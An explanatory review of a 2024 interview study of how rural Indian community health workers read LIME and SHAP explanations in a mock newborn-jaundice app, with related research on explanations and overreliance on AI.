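# Okolo, Agarwal, Dell and Vashistha's Study of AI Explanations for Novice Users in Rural India

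## The study and the app it showed to health workers

Community health workers are local people, usually women, who provide basic health services after a few weeks of medical training. In India they are called Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs). For *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 35 ASHAs in rural India about a mock app that appeared to diagnose jaundice in newborns from a photo and explain its answer. The workers misread the explanations but trusted the app anyway, and they still wanted it to include explanations.

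The study belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops ways to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A model that classifies photos contains too many numbers for anyone to follow how it works, so an explanation method produces something simpler, such as a copy of the photo with the regions that most influenced the output coloured in. Okolo and colleagues wanted to know how health workers interpret such pictures and how designers could make them easier for the workers to understand.

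AI tools were already reaching these workers. Developers had built software to help them diagnose diseases, read rapid diagnostic tests and plan home visits, partly to make up for limited medical training. But Okolo (2023) argued that methods for explaining AI mostly benefit people with specialist knowledge, such as machine-learning developers. Experiments that tested these methods on lay people relied mainly on online crowd workers in the United States. When Okolo, Dell and Vashistha reviewed the literature in 2022, they found only a handful of studies that involved end users in the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

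In a forerunner of the study, *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 health workers in Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India, by telephone in the summer of 2020. They first sent each worker a short video in which a health worker diagnoses a baby's pneumonia with a phone app. None of the 21 knew what artificial intelligence was, and the script included a warning that the app sometimes makes mistakes, but 17 said they would trust it.

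The later, four-author paper reports the interviews and their results. Okolo, Agarwal, Dell and Vashistha submitted it to the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* in January 2023. It was still under review that September, when Okolo (2023) drew up a curriculum vitae. The journal accepted it in December 2023 after a revision and published it in April 2024, with Okolo and Agarwal as equal first authors. "Navigating the Limits of AI Explainability" is a separate three-page paper that Okolo published alone in 2023, and it cites the interview study. Okolo also used that title for an online talk on 23 February 2023, which Penn State's *CSRAI Young Achievers Lecture* (2023) announced.

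### LIME and SHAP

The mock app imitated LIME and SHAP, the two most popular methods for explaining single predictions. Both estimate feature importance, which is how much one part of the input, such as a region of a photo, pushed the model towards or away from its output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. For a photo, the software cuts the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. Then it fits a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original photo. The linear model has one number for each patch, which is positive if greying out the patch tends to lower the score for "moderate jaundice" and negative if it tends to raise the score.

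LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the original model, L measures how badly g imitates f, π gives more weight to errors near the original photo, and Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of patches. The explanation holds only for images close to that photo. A list of present and absent patches can also fail to capture what a model has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro", which no such list can explain. A jaundice model that judged the overall tone of the skin would be similarly hard to explain.

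To test whether explanations help people judge a model, LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. After seeing ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, 10 of 27 people trusted it to work well in the real world. After the same people saw the explanations, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. In another test, people with no expertise in machine learning, recruited on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, were good at using explanations to pick the better of two text classifiers. LIME's developers therefore considered lay users from the start, though the ones they recruited there had all used a computer before.

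Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each adds. In SHAP, the payoff is the model's score and the players are the features. In an invented example, a model scores a photo for "moderate jaundice", and the photo has two regions, a yellow torso and normal-looking feet.

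| Regions visible to the model | Score for "moderate jaundice" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Torso only | 0.50 |
| Feet only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The torso's contribution to the score depends on whether it is revealed before or after the feet. If the torso comes first, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.50, a gain of 0.20. If the feet are already visible, it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.80, a gain of 0.40. The torso's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 0.30. The feet add 0.10 when they come first and 0.30 when they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between the starting score of 0.30 and the final score of 0.80.

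The feet look healthy but still have a feature importance of 0.20. Feature importance measures how much a region influences the model's answer, and a healthy-looking region can influence it a lot. Yellow feet would point to severe jaundice, so normal feet help the model reach the answer "moderate".

With more than two features, the average runs over every order in which they could come into view. The general formula for feature i is

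φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. With two features both weights are one half, as in the example. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this one has three properties: the starting score and the features' numbers together sum to the model's actual score, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb and can break the first and third of these. The price of SHAP is computation. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, and most models cannot run with part of their input missing, so in practice the software estimates the values from samples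 and fills the gaps with averages.

### The mock app

Okolo and colleagues built their app as a design probe, a mock-up that researchers hand to people to draw out their reactions. They modelled it on BiliCam, an existing AI app for detecting newborn jaundice, and built the screens in Figma, an interface design program. They ran it on an iPad Pro because they wanted a larger screen than a phone's.

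An interviewer first demonstrated the app. The health worker then photographed a life-size baby doll that the team had coloured yellow, and the app displayed a diagnosis of jaundice and its severity. Two explanation screens followed, one in the style of LIME and one in the style of SHAP. No machine-learning model ran. The researchers chose "moderate" or "severe" before each interview, and the highlighted regions were drawings prepared in advance. Because every doll was yellow and every diagnosis was jaundice, the study could not measure how often workers would accept a false alarm.

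The drawings followed Kramer's rule, a guide to judging newborn jaundice by eye. Jaundice yellows the skin when a substance called bilirubin builds up in the blood, and as the condition worsens the yellow spreads from the head down towards the hands and feet. The rule ties the spread to a range of bilirubin levels:

| Level | Where the skin is yellow | Bilirubin (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head and neck | 4–8 |
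| 2 | Upper trunk | 5–12 |
| 3 | Lower trunk and thighs | 8–16 |
| 4 | Arms and lower legs | 11–18 |
| 5 | Palms and soles | 18 or more |

The ranges overlap a good deal. A reading of 12 fits levels 2, 3 and 4.

The team reduced the five levels to two pictures. For moderate jaundice the screens highlighted the shoulders, arms, torso and legs, and for severe jaundice only the hands and feet. The severe picture makes sense as feature importance, because a badly jaundiced baby is yellow nearly all over but the hands and feet distinguish severe jaundice from moderate. The moderate picture represents feature importance less faithfully, because it doesn't count normal-looking feet as evidence. Every part highlighted in the two pictures was also one that jaundice turns yellow, so neither picture made the difference between importance and symptoms clear, as the feet in the Shapley example do.

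The LIME screen showed the original photo of the baby and a copy with coloured regions, beside a bar running from low to high importance. (The published caption calls the diagnosis on this screen "mild" in one sentence and "moderate" in another.) The SHAP screen showed the original photo and three annotated copies, one for each severity, in order of the model's supposed confidence. With "severe" as the answer, the order was severe, mild, moderate. Coloured boxes covered parts of each copy, and below them was a scale of SHAP values. Since there was no model to produce these values, the team copied numbers unrelated to jaundice from an example in the SHAP documentation.

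The team changed the standard colours of the explanations before the first interview. LIME normally uses green for regions that count towards the answer and red for regions that count against it, while SHAP uses red for regions that count towards it and blue for those against. At a workshop, staff of the team's partner organisation objected to the red. Public health messages in the area use red for danger, and a LIME picture would have put it on the parts of the baby that had no jaundice. The team therefore used yellow for high importance in both methods, with grey for low importance in LIME and green in SHAP. It also translated the text into Hindi. The new colours could still mislead, since yellow is also the colour of jaundice.

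### The interviews

The study's partner, a grassroots organisation that runs community health programmes in western Uttar Pradesh, contacted health workers and booked those who were interested. All 35 participants were women, as is standard for the job in India. They were between 30 and 54 years old and had done the work for 14 years on average, so they were novices only with the technology. Twenty-six used smartphones, some for just two months, and the other 9 had basic phones. None used a computer. Thirteen had finished middle school, 15 had finished high school, and 7 held a university degree.

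The interviews took place in a closed room at community health centres. Three of the authors attended each one. One asked questions while the other two took notes and photos. A woman from the partner organisation's field staff also sat in. The authors wanted participants to feel comfortable, but the arrangement may also have made it harder for them to criticise an app brought by the organisation's guests.

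The interviewers first asked each woman about her background and how she recognised jaundice. After the app showed its diagnosis, but before it showed any explanation, they asked how she thought it had reached that result. She then thought aloud while looking at one explanation screen and answered questions about what it meant and what she liked or disliked. She did the same with the other screen, then chose between the two and said whether she would want such explanations in a real app. Asking about the diagnosis first let the researchers separate what the women believed about the app itself from what the explanations added.

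The team collected 15 hours of recordings, about 26 minutes per participant, and 57 pages of notes. After translating the recordings into English, they used inductive thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of text with short codes and group the codes into themes without fixing the categories beforehand. Two authors coded three interviews separately, reconciled their differences, and compared notes after each further interview until their coding agreed. They then divided up the rest. The analysis produced 121 codes under five themes, covering how the women interpreted the app, how they interpreted explanations in general, their preferences, and each of the two methods. The team reports many individual interpretations but few counts, mostly writing "most" or "a few" instead of giving numbers.

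The team kept redrawing the explanations between interviews as it discovered misunderstandings, so the 35 women did not all see the same screens.

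## How the health workers read the explanations

Most of the health workers thought the highlighted parts of the baby were the parts with jaundice. Okolo and colleagues had meant the highlighting to show feature importance, meaning which parts had pushed the model towards its answer. One participant, P05, thought the outlines on the LIME picture marked the infected parts of the body. Another, P07, thought the yellow boxes on the SHAP picture marked infected parts and the green boxes marked healthy ones.

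Most of the workers had never heard of AI. Nearly all of them could say what the app was for, but not how it reached a diagnosis, and they often compared the process to magic. Only a few guessed that it looked at the colour of the skin. The rest relied on what they knew about sick babies. P18, for example, thought the app had found jaundice because the doll looked cranky. Someone who doesn't know that a model weighs parts of a photo is unlikely to understand that a coloured patch shows how it weighed them.

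The pictures also overrode what the women already knew. A baby with jaundice has it throughout the body, even where the skin looks normal. All the workers showed they understood this when they talked about the disease by itself, but with an explanation in front of them, they said some parts of the baby had "more" jaundice than others.

The team's main example is P35. An interviewer asked her why the baby's foot was not yellow, and she replied that there was "less jaundice in the foot, more in the rest of the body". But according to the team, the foot mattered because its normal colour pushed the model towards "moderate" and away from "severe", as with the healthy feet in the Shapley example.

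P35 could not have worked this out from the drawing for moderate jaundice, which did not highlight the feet. Comparing that drawing with Kramer's rule shows that it was not a consistent map of either illness or importance:

| Part of the body | Skin in moderate jaundice | Does it help to identify "moderate"? | Highlighted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Yellow | No, it is yellow at every severity | No |
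| Torso | Yellow | Yes, it helps to rule out mild | Yes |
| Feet | Normal | Yes, they help to rule out severe | No |

Jaundice starts in the face, yet the LIME screen coloured the face grey, which was the best clue that the picture did not show illness. When an interviewer asked P06 about the grey face, she attributed it to the baby having darker skin, which let her keep reading the rest of the picture as showing where the baby had jaundice.

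P35 also said that the baby's feet looked yellow, and P33 listed feet among the parts the app had circled for moderate jaundice. Translation may have added to the confusion about feet, because the everyday Hindi word for foot, *pair*, can also mean leg.

People with far more training have read such pictures in the same way. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) notes that many medical-imaging studies used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model, to show where the disease was. Arun and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight common techniques on scans of collapsed lungs and of pneumonia. All eight performed worse than networks built to locate abnormalities. On the collapsed-lung scans, five of the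 eight also failed a test in which the researchers randomised the model's internal numbers, which suggests that those maps were also a poor guide to what influenced the model. The health workers' reading was therefore natural, but it would have been unsafe even if the app had used a real model.

### Colours, pictures and numbers

The workers knew colour codes from public health materials: green meant safe, yellow meant a warning, red meant danger, and grey or blue meant a lack of blood. The team had therefore removed red before the interviews, but yellow, green and grey still had medical meanings. P06 concluded from the yellow patches on the LIME picture that the baby was in moderate danger. The team had outlined each patch in a darker yellow to separate it from the rest of the body, but P20 took the dark edges to mean that the jaundice was worse there and was trying to spread.

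Okolo and colleagues report that only one of the 35 women made effective use of the colour bar, the key to low and high importance. Several noticed that the LIME bar was yellower at the top than at the bottom but couldn't connect this with the picture. P04 read the bar as a gauge of the disease and, because about three-quarters of it was yellow, concluded that the child had jaundice in three parts out of four. P17 thought the baby had some chance of surviving as long as the bar did not turn completely grey, and she took the word "less" beside it to mean a lack of blood. The count of one in 35 is the paper's most precise figure on comprehension, but 35 may be too high a denominator, because later versions replaced the bar with a written key and some of the women may never have seen it.

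Both screens showed the baby's picture more than once. P17 first said that the original photo and the coloured copy on the LIME screen showed the same baby, then that the second baby was sicker. P04 and P05 thought the pictures showed several babies with different levels of jaundice, while P03 and P06 thought they showed one baby getting worse. The team labelled the original "The image you entered" in Hindi, but most workers still did not understand what it was for.

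The SHAP screen was harder because it had four pictures. Three were annotated copies of the same photo, showing what counted for or against "mild", "moderate" and "severe". To understand them, the workers had to imagine answers that the model could have given but did not. They took the labels literally and thought the copy marked "severe" showed a baby with severe jaundice. P28 read the sequence as a medical history in which the baby had moderate jaundice, improved to mild with medicine and then relapsed into severe.

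Some women tried to check their reading by counting the yellow boxes, assuming that the "severe" picture had that label because it had the most. This worked when the diagnosis was severe, but when it was moderate, the "moderate" picture had more boxes than the "severe" one, because the torso and limbs cover a larger area than the hands and feet. Some workers noticed the conflict and suggested that either the labels or their own understanding must be wrong. They were reasoning carefully from a mistaken assumption, and nothing on the screen could help them find the mistake.

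A number line ran under the SHAP pictures, with negative values for regions that counted against an answer and positive values for regions that counted towards it. Few workers noticed it. P02 saw that the numbers rose from left to right and took them for degrees of severity, which implied that the pictures above should run from mild to severe. The team had arranged the pictures by the model's supposed confidence, and some women said that the order was wrong. Many read -0.000010 as 10, which turns a tiny value against an answer into a value a million times larger in its favour. The numbers were placeholders, so the workers could not have learned anything about jaundice from them even by reading them correctly.

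The workers almost always read the diagnosis at the top of the screen, but they skipped most of the other text unless an interviewer asked them to read it. Limited schooling does not fully explain this, because over 60% had at least finished high school. The team had chosen picture-based methods partly because earlier research found that graphics suit people with low literacy. *Better Together?* (2024) cites an experiment in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones. If that also holds for health workers, written explanations may have helped them more than the visual ones they turned to first.

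The workers relied on the line at the top of the screen. According to the published caption of the LIME screen, that line read "mild", while the highlighting below it was for "moderate". The caption may be wrong, since the team planned to use diagnoses of moderate and severe. If the workers saw the screen as described, the one piece of text they could be expected to read contradicted the picture, and some of their confusion was justified.

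The team used the word "prediction" to discourage workers from treating the output as a firm diagnosis, but the closest Hindi word also means "prophecy". P10 concluded that the app gave an uncertain answer and that a doctor would give the real one. The paper lists this as a language barrier, but P10 was closer than most of the other workers to understanding what a model's prediction is.

### The redesigns

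The team first tried a colour with fewer medical associations. In a new LIME picture, dark pink marked the parts that contributed more to the prediction and light pink the parts that contributed less, and a written key replaced the colour bar. Pink did not suggest danger to the workers the way red would have. But they still made the main mistake of assuming that dark pink parts had more severe jaundice.

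Next the team removed colour altogether. On the SHAP screen, circles now marked the more important regions and squares the less important ones. The shapes had no fill, so the workers could see the baby's skin through them. Some women then talked about the regions differently. P29 pointed to the circles and said that, in her experience, those areas were the most useful for diagnosing jaundice. She was describing what helps a health worker rather than what had influenced the app, but her reading was much closer to feature importance than "these parts are infected". With some help from the interviewers, workers who saw this version reached an initial understanding of SHAP.

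For LIME, the team removed the original photo and left a single picture with outlines around the important parts. Written labels marked these parts as contributing more to the prediction and the rest of the body as contributing less. The workers still looked only at the picture until an interviewer asked them to read the labels. Some then began to understand, including P25, P33 and P35. P33 said that the stomach, feet, chest and shoulders played a larger role in identifying moderate jaundice, and that the other parts were "informing the computer less". P31 misread the picture in a new way, thinking the stomach had contributed most because it had the biggest circle, although the circle's size reflected only the size of the stomach.

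The team also tried several ways to convey the model's confidence, which the first SHAP screen had shown only through the order of the pictures, but none worked. When one version added percentages, P28 ignored the percent sign and took "95% confidence" for a body temperature. Thermometers in India usually show Fahrenheit, and 95 degrees is a little below normal. Her reading stopped making sense when she came to the other two pictures, labelled 3% and 2%. P24 thought the numbers showed symptoms declining and could not see why "moderate" had 95 and "severe" only 3. Another version used words, from "most" to "least" confidence. P23 said these labels showed what people in the field should trust more, which is a sensible use for them, but the idea of a model's confidence remained unclear.

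In another version, the size of each picture represented confidence, and the most likely answer had the largest picture. Most workers did not notice the difference in size. When the interviewers pointed it out, many decided that the pictures showed children of different ages and that jaundice could affect a child at any age. P28 objected that a growing baby should start small, and wondered whether this one was shrinking from illness.

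### How much the redesigns helped

In their findings, Okolo and colleagues report that removing colour helped only a few workers and that most still saw the circled parts as symptoms. In the discussion, however, they write that it "drastically improved" understanding. The interviews support the first account. In a later study of ASHAs in Rajasthan, *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) likewise cite the work for "widespread misinterpretations" and do not mention an improvement.

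The paper does not report how many women saw each version, so readers cannot calculate the size of the improvement. The workers it quotes on the colourless screens all have participant numbers of 25 or higher. If the team numbered participants in the order of their interviews, perhaps only the last third saw those screens. The study also had no comparison group, and the team changed several things at once. The final LIME screen had no colour, one picture instead of two, and plainer labels. The interviewers also helped the workers and told them to read the text. Any of these could have caused the improvement.

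It is also hard to judge how deep the better understanding went. P33's explanation closely follows the labels on the screen, so she may have been repeating them, although "informing the computer" suggests she understood that the picture was about the computer's reasoning. The paper names P35 among those the colourless version helped, but it also uses her answer about the foot to illustrate the central misreading, and it does not say which answer came first. A short test would have made the women's understanding clearer, for example by asking each of them which part of a new picture had influenced the app and which part was ill.

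Some of the misreadings also need caution, because the workers kept changing their interpretations whenever the interviewers asked again, and most hadn't noticed the picture size until someone asked about it. A guess made to satisfy an interviewer is weaker evidence than a belief a worker would act on with a real baby. The interviews do establish that the workers didn't understand the screens as the team intended, since almost all the women said they were confused and many asked for help.

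The choice of yellow may have encouraged the main misreading, because a yellow patch meant to show importance looked like a picture of the symptom on a yellow baby. The study did not test this inference from the design, but the inference fits the progress that some women made with plain shapes. Yellow cannot be the whole cause, though, because the misreading persisted with pink and, for most workers, without any colour.

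Okolo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the failure came from the way they drew the explanations, the complexity of the medical information, or LIME and SHAP themselves. Studies with other users and simpler charts help narrow down the cause.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people online several kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk. Nearly two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, though most knew little or nothing about machine learning. When shown a feature-importance chart, 68% correctly judged a statement that the chart could confirm or refute. Many also drew conclusions that the chart could not support, such as that a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk. Those who over-read the explanations were more confident than those who recognised the limits, whereas the health workers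 mostly knew that they did not understand the explanations they were shown.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found a similar gap using SHAP charts about credit applications. Participants who received only the chart and a short note correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from the chart, but recognised when a question could not be answered from it only 28.7% of the time. In interviews with nine other lay people, showing several explanations side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes, and some participants took apparent agreement between two charts as proof that they were right. Each health worker also saw two explanations, so the second may have done little to correct her reading of the first.

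These charts had no drawing of a yellow baby, and their readers were used to screens, yet people still inferred things that feature importance does not show. So part of the problem is probably feature importance itself, which covers less than people tend to ask about. But the online participants could usually read the chart's basic message, and most of the health workers could not. The workers' additional difficulty may have come from the drawings, the medical content, or their unfamiliarity with such displays, and the study cannot separate these causes.

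## Whether explanations cause overreliance

Most of the health workers trusted the app's diagnosis before they saw any explanation. Okolo and colleagues report that the explanations strengthened this trust, even though the workers had misread them. In the paper's introduction, Okolo and colleagues refer to "high levels of AI overreliance" around such tools. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. If explanations that people cannot understand increase overreliance, adding explanations to a health app could harm patients.

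Okolo and her colleagues argue that the workers compared the app to a measuring device and so took its output as a measurement. They also argue that the workers doubted their own knowledge of jaundice when an explanation contradicted it, and trusted the app more once they had seen an explanation. The interviews give good evidence that the workers thought of the app as an accurate device, but much weaker evidence about the explanations' effects.

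### The comparison with measuring devices

When the interviewers asked how the app worked, P04 said it checked for jaundice "the same way a thermometer checks for fever". P02 compared it to thermometers and blood pressure monitors and asked how she was supposed to know how such machines work, adding, "They just do." Other workers mentioned weighing scales and COVID-19 tests. None of these devices explains its result, and when a medical test produces a detailed report, a doctor usually interprets it. Many workers were therefore uncomfortable with being expected to understand how the app had reached its answer. Some accepted that they needed to know enough to use the app safely and explain the result to families.

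They also trusted the app as much as the devices. P08 said that "a machine can never be wrong", and P15 thought it natural for a computerised system to give the right result.

Comparing AI to a thermometer was a reasonable guess for someone who had never heard of AI. A worker who has used thermometers for years has seen that children who feel hot have high readings, and she can retake a reading that looks odd. But a model that classifies photos can be right about one baby and badly wrong about the next, for example because the light is different. A second photo in the same light may produce the same mistake.

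*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence in a system, and reliance as practical dependence based on consistent performance and verifiable outputs. By these definitions, the workers had good grounds to rely on their thermometers. They could trust the app but had no such grounds to rely on it, because they had used it for only a few minutes and had no record of its performance.

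The researchers' presentation may have encouraged the comparison. The interviewers told the women that the app was designed to diagnose jaundice from a picture, and the top of each explanation screen gave a "bilirubin level" and the severity. Laboratories measure bilirubin in blood, so the app looked like a measuring device. The paper does not mention any warning that the app could be wrong, but a warning might not have helped much, since most workers in the earlier study trusted its app despite being warned.

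### What the interviews can show

Okolo and colleagues write that workers doubted their own understanding of jaundice, rather than the AI, when an explanation went against their intuition. The paper gives no count or quotation to support this. Some of its other examples suggest otherwise, since the women who questioned the labels and the order of the SHAP pictures were willing to criticise the screen. However, the paper does not report that any of them rejected the diagnosis.

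Workers may have deferred to the app partly for reasons unrelated to its explanations. P06 said the app was useful because it could measure how much jaundice a baby had, which she could not do herself. A worker who believes this has little reason to challenge the app's answer about severity, whether or not the app explains it.

The paper also gives no count or example for the claim that explanations strengthened trust. Because the interviewers asked about the diagnosis before the explanation, they could have noticed a change in how a woman talked about the app. But they did not measure her trust before or after the explanation, or ask her to decide what to do about a baby. By the end she had spent longer with the app and the people who brought it, which could have made her sound more confident in it.

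A more basic problem is that the app was never clearly wrong, because it always diagnosed jaundice in a yellow doll. Workers who agreed with it were therefore not overrelying on it. The team did not test whether workers would accept a wrong severity, and the app never called a yellow doll healthy. With a real baby, that would be the most dangerous mistake to accept, because the family might not take the baby to a doctor.

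To find out whether explanations cause overreliance, researchers would need to give some workers the diagnosis alone and others the diagnosis with an explanation, choosing the groups at random. They would need to include wrong diagnoses and record how often the workers followed them. The effect on overreliance would then be

Pr(follow | wrong answer, explanation) − Pr(follow | wrong answer, no explanation)

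where Pr(follow | …) is the probability that a worker follows the app under those conditions. A positive result would mean that explanations increase overreliance. The researchers would also need the same difference for right answers, since an explanation could make people accept everything more often, or help them tell good advice from bad.

The interviews provide none of these probabilities. Many workers deferred to the app when they talked about it, but this does not show that explanations caused the deference or that it would lead to worse decisions. Okolo and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their introduction, writing that health workers "have the potential to defer to explanations", which is closer to what they found.

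### Experiments with and without explanations

Researchers have run many experiments of this kind with other users. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) summarised the earlier ones as showing that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse, unless the designers forced people to think before accepting an answer. In tasks where people and the AI performed about equally well, explanations seemed to make people follow both right and wrong answers more often.

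Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was because checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task alone. They tested this idea in five studies, in which a total of 731 people looked for maze exits with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, where checking an explanation was much less work than solving the maze, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with hard tasks.

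According to this account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. The health workers found the explanations so hard to understand that they could hardly use them to check the diagnosis. Even a worker who read them correctly could have checked little, because a highlighted torso does not show whether "moderate" is the right diagnosis. In the maze studies, people could follow a suggested route and see whether it hit a wall. Those studies therefore give no reason to expect the jaundice screens to reduce overreliance, or to increase it, since an explanation that saves no effort should leave people's choices unchanged.

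Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all measuring how many yes-or-no decisions people got right. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that gain came from the predictions. Compared with AI predictions alone, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). This added benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and only 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Feature-based explanations, which include LIME and SHAP, added 0.11, but Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation.

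These figures describe performance, and performance can improve while overreliance gets worse. In an invented example, an AI system is right in 80 out of 100 cases:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the user follows | 80% (64 of 80) | 90% (72 of 80) |
| Wrong answers the user follows | 50% (10 of 20) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Correct decisions in total | 74 | 76 |

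The user makes two more correct decisions with explanations because she follows more of the AI's many right answers, but she also accepts six more of its wrong ones. Haag's small average gain could therefore occur whether explanations increase overreliance, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis to find out when explanations help. They compared each human–AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever had performed better. Teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than this baseline when people received explanations but did not learn whether their decisions had been correct, and 0.30 better when people received both explanations and this feedback.

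The second estimate is uncertain. It is based on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked several of these differences and found the same pattern, but they describe their analysis as "by no means definitive".

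Feedback may help explain why it is usually safe to trust a thermometer but might not be safe to trust a new app. Health workers have had years to learn how well thermometers work. The jaundice interviews included no feedback. In real use, it might come late or not at all, since a worker who sends a baby to a clinic may never hear the blood test result. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

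Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested reliance more directly in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people online to judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each participant judged 12 cars, first alone and then after seeing an AI recommendation. About half the participants also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and they gave no feedback. On average, each person gave up a correct first answer for a wrong recommendation once, and corrected a wrong first answer only 0.6 times.

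Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful switches (−0.255). But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches (0.211 and 0.217). The three associations sum to 0.173, so greater perceived transparency was associated with somewhat more overreliance overall.

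This resembles what Okolo and colleagues feared, but it doesn't show that explanations caused harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but measured the feeling of transparency with a survey after the task. People who already tended to defer to the AI may also have rated it as clearer. The correlation between actually seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200.

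The experiments therefore do not support a general rule that explanations cause overreliance. Their participants could also mostly use the displays they were shown, whereas the health workers mistook importance in the explanations for a sign of illness. Someone who misreads an explanation as extra medical evidence might trust the AI more than if she understood it, but none of these experiments tested that.

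### Wrong advice from a chatbot

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) provides the closest evidence on similar users. It studied 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, who were about 41 years old on average and had done the job for 15 years, much like the participants in Uttar Pradesh. The study tested whether ASHAs responded differently to the same advice when it seemed to come from different sources. It did not involve LIME, SHAP or any other explanation of how a model reached its answer.

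The researchers made still pictures of WhatsApp chats with four imaginary chatbots. The first gave plain information, the second described what most ASHAs in the area did, the third told the story of a fellow ASHA, and the fourth cited health department guidelines. The third attributed its advice about the BCG tuberculosis vaccine to "Radhika, an ASHA in your area".

Each woman saw four questions and answers and said whether she would follow the advice. Half the answers were wrong. Two of the questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine. The other two covered situations where the official rule was hard to apply, such as a family that opposes a mother's wish to give birth in a health facility. For that question, the wrong answer was to stop trying to persuade the family.

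| Source of the advice | Routine: followed when correct | Routine: followed when wrong | Difficult: followed when correct | Difficult: followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most ASHAs do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

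Wadhwa and colleagues measured calibrated trust as the share of correct advice that ASHAs followed minus the share of wrong advice they followed. For routine questions, the health department chatbot scored 81.4 percentage points and the plain one 26.3. The chatbot with the fellow ASHA's story scored −15.0, meaning they followed its wrong advice more often than its correct advice. They also liked it best, preferring it in 53 of its 61 comparisons with the other chatbots. They preferred the health department chatbot in only 11 of its comparisons.

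Each percentage in the table is based on 11 to 21 answers. The 9.1% is one answer out of 11, and the 7.1% is one out of 14. The women only said what they would do, and they saw single replies rather than having a conversation. But the gap between the two chatbots is large. Across both kinds of question, ASHAs accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers that came with a colleague's story, but only 2 of 25 that came from the health department.

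The plain chatbot, the most useful comparison for the jaundice study, offered no explanation and no appeal to colleagues or officials, but the women still accepted 18 of its 33 wrong answers. So ASHAs can overrely on a machine even when it gives no explanation, and the explanations may have contributed little to the high trust that Okolo and colleagues observed.

The fellow ASHA's story, however, supports part of their concern. It added no medical evidence but made wrong advice more persuasive. The chatbot falsely claimed that a child who misses the measles–rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. One woman had never heard this, but she accepted it because the chatbot said another ASHA had advised the same, and she thought it might be a new rule she had not learned. Okolo and colleagues describe this kind of self-doubt. A highlighted picture that a worker takes for medical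 evidence could have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this with ASHAs.

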